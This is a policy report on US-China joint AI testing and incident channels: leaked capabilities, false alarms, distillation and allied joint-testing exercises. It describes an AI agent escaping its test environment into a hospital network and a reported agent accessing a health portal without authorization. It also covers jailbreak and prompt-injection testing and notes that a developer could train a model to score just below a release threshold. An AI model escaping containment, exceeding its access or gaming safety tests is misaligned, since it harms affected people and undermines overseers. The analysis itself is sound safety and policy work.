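# Risks of testing AI jointly with rival states and of AI incident channels: leaked capabilities, false alarms and escalation

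## What joint AI tests and incident channels are, and how they can go wrong

In a joint test, bodies from two or more states design, run or interpret an evaluation of an AI model together. An incident channel is an agreed line that one government uses to tell another about a serious AI incident, and each message sent through it is a notice. Both are harder between rivals than between friendly governments, because each side has to give information to a country it is trying to outdo and decide how far to believe what it receives. The main case is the United States and China. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel, and in November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

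### One test and one notice

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced AI models, are the natural choice to run a joint test. (Some have changed their names; Britain's is now the AI Security Institute.) Suppose that institutes from two countries want to know how well a new model can break into computers. They build a sealed copy of a company's network, plant some known flaws in it, and give the model a goal, such as reading a protected file on the far side of the network. To reach the file, the model has to find a weak machine, steal a password, move to the next machine and so on. The testers record how far it gets over many attempts. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers set it up badly, so they rewrite the instructions, supply better tools and allow more time to get the model's best performance. This is called elicitation. The two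 institutes then compare their logs and try to agree on what the score means.

The institutes can do all of this by sending the model tasks through an interface, while the developer keeps the model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model without permission and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A partner in a joint test would normally get much less access than that, though it may still see the tasks, the model's answers and the tricks that raised the score.

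As an example of an incident notice, suppose a company is testing an agent, a program built on an AI model that takes actions on a computer without a person approving each one. The agent escapes its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in a rival country, where the laboratory and appointment systems begin to fail. The hospital's technicians see an intrusion from abroad and cannot easily tell whether a government ordered it. If the company's government knows what has happened, it can send a notice identifying the agent, with details of when it escaped and how to block it, and a statement that no official directed it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave much the same example, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, when VOA interviewed him after the September agreement. According to a text from the Center for International Security and Strategy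 at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the reason to want such a line is that the major powers mistrust each other so much that one could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

### The harms and the benefit

Four things can go wrong. The first is capability leakage, in which cooperation gives a rival knowledge or access that helps it build or use dangerous AI capabilities. For example, an institute that learns how its partner got a model to carry out a break-in can try the same method itself. The second is a false alarm, a notice sent in good faith about an incident that did not happen or had another cause. The government that receives it may take needless hostile precautions. The third is deception, in which a government deliberately reports an invented incident or presents its own attack as an accident. The fourth is securitization, which means presenting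 an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. Officials who come to see AI this way can reduce cooperation by restricting the contacts between scientists that joint work depends on.

The benefit of joint tests and incident channels is shared situational awareness, which means that both sides have a similar and roughly accurate picture of capabilities and incidents. A government with such a picture is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Diplomats have long called such arrangements confidence-building measures. These are agreed practices, such as giving notice of a military exercise, that aim to reduce misreading between rivals without limiting their arms. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the US-China talks in those terms at a panel covered by VOA. He thought dialogue could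 help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI, but that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship can bear. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

McGuire's last point is a problem for both joint tests and incident channels. When the gap is small, a little leaked knowledge matters more, and both governments have reason to say less. But a notice needs detail to convince the other side. In the hospital case, the convincing details would be which flaw the agent used, what its logs contain and why the company's monitoring missed it. These are the details a company or security service would most want to keep secret. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its durability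 would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden, and both sides issued readouts. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and says it produced no major agreement. No second official meeting followed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology and the growing number of incidents.

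President Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 (Fudan University, 2026) restarted the process. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no time frame, and the United States had issued nothing similar when the Washington think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump's remarks to reporters on the flight home suggested that the leaders' discussion of AI had covered little beyond shared safety standards.

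By July, the talks were reportedly planned for September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before President Xi's return visit. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* said that Bessent was expected to lead the American side and that the two countries' science chiefs, Michael Kratsios and Yin Hejun, had already met on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina.

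The talks then took place inside a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, on 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", during its eighth round. The earlier Geneva meeting was not part of that mechanism. The arrangement has some merit, since the trade negotiators were meeting anyway and had authority from both leaders. But a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks as well as the trade talks.

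### Two texts, two names

Trump and Xi's summit in Washington ended on 25 September. It produced no formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The only written text is a passage in each government's own list of results.

The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), published online that evening. As reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), it says that the two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", will hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government's text is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and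 the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the State Council, China's cabinet, confirmed it the next day. The text calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", places the next exchange "in November 2026", and says the channel is for "AI incidents".

The two governments give different accounts of whether they agreed on a name for the technology. According to the fact sheet, the leaders settled on "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies", but the Chinese list does not include this point. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, which also quotes Trump's claim that Xi had seemed to like the term.

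The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers "SI" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. His officials use the term for AI in general, but researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human in almost every field. That narrower definition would exclude the agent in the hospital network and every other AI system that has gone wrong so far. Neither government appears to intend this, but an official who must decide quickly whether to send a notice will need a definition, and the phrase "applicable emerging technologies" does not provide one.

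### November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest account of what the Americans wanted in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", in remarks that The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried from Reuters. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and he confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Exchanging practices is a step towards joint testing, but each country could describe its methods and still test only its own models. Even this limited exchange carries a risk, because methods can leak as well as results.

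Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The result that drew the most notice was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent claimed the leaders had reached, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contained this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was broader and said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Trump said that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed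 definitions, as the Czech site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

A statement of principle can remain that vague, at least for a while, but an incident channel needs clearer terms because somebody has to operate it.

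### What is still undefined

By 4 December 2026 neither government had published terms for the channel. The largest gap is the threshold for how serious an incident must be before one side has to notify the other. The specialists who spoke to VOA had different events in mind. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. According to the Australian government, an OpenAI agent gained such access to a health data portal in Australia in 2026. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would produce early warnings, but also many notices about events that turn out to be trivial or misunderstood. Under Chan's, a hospital's systems might already be down before either side had to notify the other.

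Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Neither government's text makes this distinction. It matters because a state is unlikely to give notice of its own attack, and a message about someone else's attack would be closer to an accusation or an inquiry than to a warning. Sisson added that both leaders should learn quickly of an incident involving nuclear command systems, which implies at least two levels of urgency and some rule for telling them apart.

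It is also unclear who will staff the line. Triolo expected it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. So far the visible figures have been Bessent and the trade negotiators. According to Xinhua, the two militaries also intend to conclude their own memorandum on crisis communication, and either line could plausibly handle a case in which an AI agent strayed into a defense network. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren would deal with this through a coordinating group and several subgroups, with technical officials, company representatives, and military and civilian cybersecurity staff. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They would leave military AI in the physical world to existing defense channels.

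A government can only pass on what it knows, and the company that built a runaway agent will usually be the first to know about it. Triolo thought both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other. This may be difficult for the American side, because a duty to report incidents is a form of regulation, though a light one. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", in a post quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). VOA reported that in Shenzhen he spoke against anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

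The last gap is what happens after a notice arrives. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue with four functions: shared definitions, routine exchange of information, procedures for notification, and consultation and review after an incident. The governments' own texts cover only the channel. If the hospital's government receives a notice, it does not know whether it may ask for the agent's logs, whether the company must shut down other copies, or whether the sender has accepted liability for the damage. The sender has no promise that the other side will hold off retaliating while it checks.

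## What governments have learned by testing AI models together

Nearly all the published evidence on joint testing comes from governments that already trust one another. Most of it comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). China is not a member, so the network's record shows how joint testing works between partners, which is probably easier than testing between rivals.

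### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first exercise in October and November 2024. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights, on public question sets, and their experts met weekly to discuss the work. They used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, partly to see how well they worked together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute acknowledged in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that two of the question sets were probably too easy to distinguish modern models. This mattered little because the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

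One of the sets, GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic word problems. Each institute showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the limits they had set on the length of answers and to how their software picked the final number out of the text. After they fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

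The scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, were further apart, this time because the institutes had chosen to write their own instructions and not because anyone had made a mistake. The British gave the model basic instructions with no examples and measured 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason before answering, and got 82.7. The gap of more than nine points shows how much elicitation can affect a score. A similar gap on a test of breaking into computer networks could have left two governments with different views of how dangerous the same model was.

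### What other languages revealed

In February 2025 the network tested whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages on Moonshot, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with crimes or with violating someone's privacy or copyright, and others were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and reviewers from the participating institutes then graded them independently.

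The reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where acceptance fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, though, one model did about 14 points worse in English than in its best other language.

The automatic grader was less reliable in Japanese, Telugu and Mandarin than in English. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, but on no more than 5% of the English. An institute that checked the grader only in English would have thought it fairly dependable. The disagreements were usually about answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man.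 The model explained what condition the sample had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

Testers also used their local knowledge to spot some bad questions. The Canadian team pointed out that one copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that helped a Canadian user copy the poem would have done nothing wrong.

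### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cyberattacks. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, but the cyber testers used code from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American institute is now called.

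In the Singapore-led strand, two models worked through tasks in nine languages with simulated tools. To pass, an agent had to refuse malicious requests, ignore malicious instructions planted in files or web pages, and still do legitimate work safely. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%. These are far below the chat scores in the second exercise, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks were different. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks for each model and language, a two-percentage-point difference is about three tasks.

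The Farsi results suggest that a model can score as safer in a language because it is worse at following instructions in that language. On tasks about sensitive information, one model's pass rate was about eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that reviewed the Farsi transcripts found many failed attempts to use the tools. They concluded that the models were worse at carrying out Farsi instructions in general, including harmful ones, and they expected safety in Farsi to fall as the models' ability improved.

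In the cyber strand, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. They started from the same settings, with ten attempts at each puzzle, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one of the two models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, that model tried a much wider range of commands on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%.

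The logs also showed faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Faults like these can make a safety test underestimate a model's capabilities, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

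The report contains an error even though many governments were involved. According to its detailed analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. The report's list of key findings reverses the two models, and so does the British summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

### Method before results

The participants in the third exercise said they cared more about method than about the models' scores. UK AISI gave two reasons: agent testing was still new, and the earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly affect results. These reasons were scientific and unrelated to secrecy, but the choice also meant that the governments had little to hide. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, the tools in the fraud strand were simulated, and the report does not name the models. A hostile reader could find some useful advice about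 test settings but would learn little about how to attack anything. The exercises are therefore good evidence that governments can work together on measurement when the material is low-risk, but weak evidence that they would share dangerous material.

The network's written guidance has been similarly cautious. Its first best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that software can grade. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. For cases like SQuAD2.0, it offers the sensible rule that evaluators should always score answers in the same way but may prompt each model differently to find out the best it can do. They should also record every change they make, so that others can judge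 whether the test was fair.

What to keep secret is a harder question, and the network's members still considered it unsettled in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute later proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian innovation ministry, ISED. Under the proposal, evaluators would not make public jailbreak methods or test questions about weapons or cyberattacks. They could still share jailbreak methods securely with trusted parties, such as the model's developers and government bodies like the network's members. A Chinese institute would not qualify as a member, because China is not in the network.

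### Tests on dangerous capabilities

Britain and the United States have gone further with each other. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI. They published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both were pre-deployment tests, in which the companies let staff from the two governments use the models before the public could.

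By 2025 companies were giving the institutes deeper access. OpenAI worked with UK AISI from May to August on preventing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave researchers from both governments access to Claude at several stages of development, and to the system it uses to find jailbreaks. UK AISI said that its evaluations had benefited from "non-public tooling and safeguard details" and praised its collaboration with CAISI. Not all of this was joint testing, since each institute also deals with companies separately. In May 2026, for example, CAISI announced its own agreements for pre-deployment tests, as covered in Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and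 xAI*.

The United States kept some of this work to itself, even with allies. When it launched the network, it also set up a taskforce to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, according to the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency that houses CAISI. Its experts came from American departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency. One of the taskforce's stated purposes was to stop adversaries from misusing American innovation.

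In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint test of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI (unrelated to the testing software) had released on 16 July. The evaluators gave the model a foothold in a simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On a separate set of 41 tasks, it produced no full exploits, while leading American models produced 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The weights were not yet public when the assessment came out, so the testers probably used the model much as a paying customer would.

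This was a joint test of a rival's model in which the rival took no part. The British and American governments each have good reason to trust the result. The Chinese government has much less, because no Chinese institute saw the logs or helped decide how hard the testers pushed the American models by comparison.

Official testing with China is hard to find in the public record. UK AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes its joint tests with the Americans and new agreements with Australia and Germany, but no test with a Chinese body. On the American side, the closest published work is unofficial. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) described nearly two years of talks in which American, Chinese and other experts wrote a document on how to test military AI, but did not test a system together.

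### The case for joint testing

The clearest benefit of joint testing is comparable measurements. Before the GSM8K teams compared their code, a government with scores of 89.9% and 96.4% could not have known whether the difference came from the model or the test. Knowing the source matters most when a score triggers a decision, such as delaying a model's release or warning another government about it.

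Joint testing also brings in a second team to catch errors, though a government could hire another team at home to look for misnamed files and badly chosen limits. Foreign partners are harder to replace when the error depends on language or law, as it did with the Japanese grading and the Canadian copyright question.

Finally, a partner has more reason to believe a result it helped produce. None of the exercises measured this, but the GSM8K case makes it plausible. A suspicious government could have taken Singapore's low score as an attempt to understate the model's abilities. Once all three teams had seen the code and logs, they had little reason for suspicion. Rivals would gain more from this than friends do, because they start with more suspicion. But the three institutes resolved the disagreement by sharing their working files, which would be far more sensitive in a test of cyberattacks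 or biological weapons than in one of school arithmetic.

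## What a partner can learn from a joint test

A joint test of cyber skills leaves behind task files, scripts, logs and scores, and a rival's engineers could use some of these within days. The break-in test would be an example if the model were American and the partner were a Chinese institute.

### From choosing a threat to writing the report

The Chinese institute starts learning before anyone runs the model, because the two sides have to choose a threat to test and the American proposal hints at what worries the US government. A request to simulate an ordinary office network reveals little, since criminals attack such networks every day. If the Americans ask to simulate the control system of a particular kind of water plant, the partner may guess that American plants use it and that someone thinks it is vulnerable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical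 AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that estimating the danger to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

The testers then build the tasks, each with a program that checks whether the model reached the goal. They usually write a solution as well, to confirm that the task is possible. The partner gains little from seeing planted flaws that are old and public, but a flaw that still exists in real products gives the partner a way into machines that run those products.

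Both sides need some access to the model to run the tasks. Through an interface, the partner can see how the model responds to each task and perhaps the reasoning it writes out first. The partner may also get a version that customers can't buy, as the British did in 2025 when OpenAI gave them models without guardrails.

A rival probably learns more that it can use directly from elicitation than from any other part of a joint test. The instructions, tools and settings that raise a score are separate from the model, so the rival can immediately try them on its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since written it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. In a cyber test, the equivalent might be a notebook that stops the model from losing track of stolen passwords,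 or a way of splitting the attack between several copies of the model. Other improvements, such as allowing more time, are already well known.

Scoring reveals less, though a detailed scheme still helps the partner. If the testers record how many of 32 steps the model completes, the partner can see where the model gets stuck and therefore which skills its developer has yet to train. A different problem arises if the two governments agree on a score above which a company should delay a release, because a developer that knows the limit could train its model to score just below it in tests while keeping the underlying skill.

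The partner learns how far ahead the other side is and whether current techniques can produce a given attack at all, even if the final report contains only a few numbers. Knowing whether the attack is possible is very useful to an engineer deciding what to work on, because it makes them much less likely to spend months on something impossible.

### One cyber test at three levels of access

How much of this reaches the partner depends mainly on its access to the model.

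| Access | What the partner sees | How it could use this | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Scores, the number of steps completed and a general description of the network | Judge how far behind it is and choose which skills to work on | The tasks, the best instructions and the model's answers |
| Query access | Every command the model tries, any visible reasoning, and how both change with new instructions or tools | Copy the tricks that raised the score, train its own model on successful attacks, and look for jailbreaks that also work on the public version | A copy of the model, and any access at all once the test ends |
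| Weights or internals | The weights themselves, or the model's internal activity as it works | With the weights, run the model without limit, train it to stop refusing and adapt it for real attacks | The training data and code, which it does not need in order to use the model |

The risk increases most when a partner goes from querying a model to holding its weights. A developer that provides an interface can count and log queries and close the account. It can do none of this once the partner has copied the weights, and it can't rely on a later agreement to get them back. Letting the partner examine the model's internal activity on the developer's own machines is less risky, but could still reveal something about how the developer built the model.

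Sharing only the results is safest, but then the partner has to take the other side's word for them. The American, British and Singaporean institutes could explain their different arithmetic scores only because they had each other's code and logs. Some test designs try to ease this trade-off, for instance by keeping test data in a sealed computing environment.

### Why a good test is also a training target

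A developer trying to improve a model needs a way to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a test with a numerical score for a dangerous capability could guide anyone trying to build a system with that capability. The developer could train several versions of a model, run each through the test and continue with the one that scores best.

A partner could also use the test to train its own models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to success. This requires a supply of tasks that software can grade without a person reading every attempt. A set of simulated networks with automatic checks supplies such tasks, but it takes skilled people a long time to build. A partner that receives the full set could skip much of this work.

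A short list of tasks would be of limited use to the partner. A model trained on only a few dozen might memorize the solutions and still fail on a network it had never seen. In that case the leak would mostly damage the test. The model would score high the next time the two governments ran it, and they couldn't easily tell whether it had become dangerous or had seen the answers. Leaking software that generates new networks on demand would be much more serious, because the partner could keep training on fresh examples.

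Bucknall and colleagues note that developers' habit of pursuing high benchmark scores can be useful when the benchmark measures safety. If companies competed to build the model that refused the most requests for help with cyberattacks, everyone might benefit. But a company could use the same list of requests to train a model that never refuses.

### Query access and distillation

A partner can also use the model's answers to train its own model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a second model to produce similar answers. Developers commonly distill their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run. In 2026 the American government and American companies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

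Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Defense One (2026). In April, Kratsios, the White House science chief, wrote in a memo that foreign groups, most of them in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. The administration planned to share information about the campaigns with American companies and look for ways to hold those responsible to account, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*.

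The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, less than three weeks before the Washington summit. The National Security Agency, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, named six Chinese companies and said which models each had targeted. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists some of the alleged methods, including false accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and prompts that get a model to write out reasoning its developer meant to hide. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

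China rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to the AP's Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) of the state-run Global Times in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Moonshot has denied that distillation caused the gains in Kimi K3 and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

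Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into industry. This makes it hard to argue that such distillation is rare, though it does not prove the claims about fraudulent accounts. The same investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials warned that some of this activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting on real theft but made no concrete commitments. The two governments therefore seem to disagree more about when distillation becomes theft than about distillation itself.

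The scale of these campaigns is somewhat reassuring for joint testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the abilities of the copying model depend partly on how many answers its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has. Suppose testers give a model ten attempts at each of 41 tasks, the number of tasks in one part of the British and American test of Kimi K3, and each attempt takes 100 exchanges. That makes 41,000 exchanges, and the campaigns Anthropic described were about 390 times as large. A joint test would therefore be a poor way for a partner to make a general copy of Claude.

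A partner that wanted only to make its own model better at hacking might gain a good deal from a joint cyber test, because nearly every exchange in the test is about breaking into computers. According to the Reuters investigation, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller one. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation would affect Chinese developers mainly in post-training, the stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. The logs of a cyber test would be most useful at that stage. They would be even more useful if the tested model had no guardrails, because they would contain answers the partner could not easily get even with many false accounts.

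The Frontier Model Forum counts the collection of a model's written reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorized distillation. Testers could therefore reduce the leak by sharing the commands a model ran but not its reasoning. They would then lose information that often helps explain why an attempt failed.

### How testing compares with other joint work

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the world's most capable AI systems, since some safety techniques also make models more useful. It could help the rival catch up, even if the best systems get no better. It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as a power grid. And it could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software that both sides use.

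They apply these risks to four kinds of work. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, for instance a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluation covers ways of testing what models can do and how safe they are. The paper gives these ratings:

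| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

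Joint work on protocols carries the least risk because people who write them mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification is nearly as safe because the two sides can limit it to facts they have both agreed to disclose. Evaluation is riskier because the testers are trying to discover something. They use elicitation techniques that a rival could copy, they may need expert knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, and a joint test gives the partner some access to the model.

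These differences are small. No area is rated above moderate. Evaluation is only half a step worse than verification in three of the four columns, and infrastructure is slightly worse than evaluation. The researchers call their ratings preliminary and based them on their own judgment rather than on measurements of leaks in real projects.

The comparison is also a little unfair to evaluation. Verification gets its low risk ratings partly on the assumption that the two sides will choose safe things to verify, though Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors walking through a data center could learn about its chips and security systems. Evaluators can choose what to test as carefully as inspectors choose what to verify. The network's test of school arithmetic would probably deserve "minimal" in every column, while a biological weapons test in which the partner held the weights would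 surely deserve worse than "moderate". The risk therefore varies more from one evaluation to another than it does between evaluation and anything else in the table.

The ranking still seems right for the tests that governments most want. Testing whether a model is good at designing attacks inevitably produces some knowledge about designing attacks, whereas two countries can verify the size of a training run without learning anything else about the model. Careful planning can limit who sees the knowledge a test produces, but can't eliminate it without defeating the purpose of the test.

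Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to compare benefits, so the table does not show which projects are most worthwhile. They say that the higher risks of evaluation and infrastructure are no reason to avoid working together on them. Negotiating a shared definition of an incident is very safe, but it would not help either government find out that a new model can take over a hospital's network. A riskier project could easily be the better one if it prevents a bigger mistake.

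They also distinguish the software that runs tests from the tests themselves. They see little risk in sharing a platform such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, because it need not contain any dangerous tasks or special elicitation methods.

### How long the secrets last

The harm from a leak depends on how much the rival learns beyond what it would soon have known anyway. For much of a joint test, that may be little. Researchers publish many elicitation methods, and Cybench and other sets of hacking puzzles are public. Anyone can download an open-weight model and experiment for as long as they like to find out how to get the best performance from it.

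The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by months rather than years on many public measures, though the gap varies a lot by task, as the British and American test of Kimi K3 showed. If a rival would work out a trick alone in six months, teaching it the trick today saves it at most six months. Secrets about one generation of models lose value when the next one arrives and needs different instructions.

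That period could get longer. Moonshot has usually released a major model about every six months, but it expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts some of the foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. If the rule works as intended, the gap between the two countries will grow, and a leaked technique will save a Chinese developer more time. American officials would then have more reason not to share their methods.

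The argument that secrets expire is reasonable for elicitation tricks, scores and most general methods, though even six months can matter between countries that both think they are in a close race.

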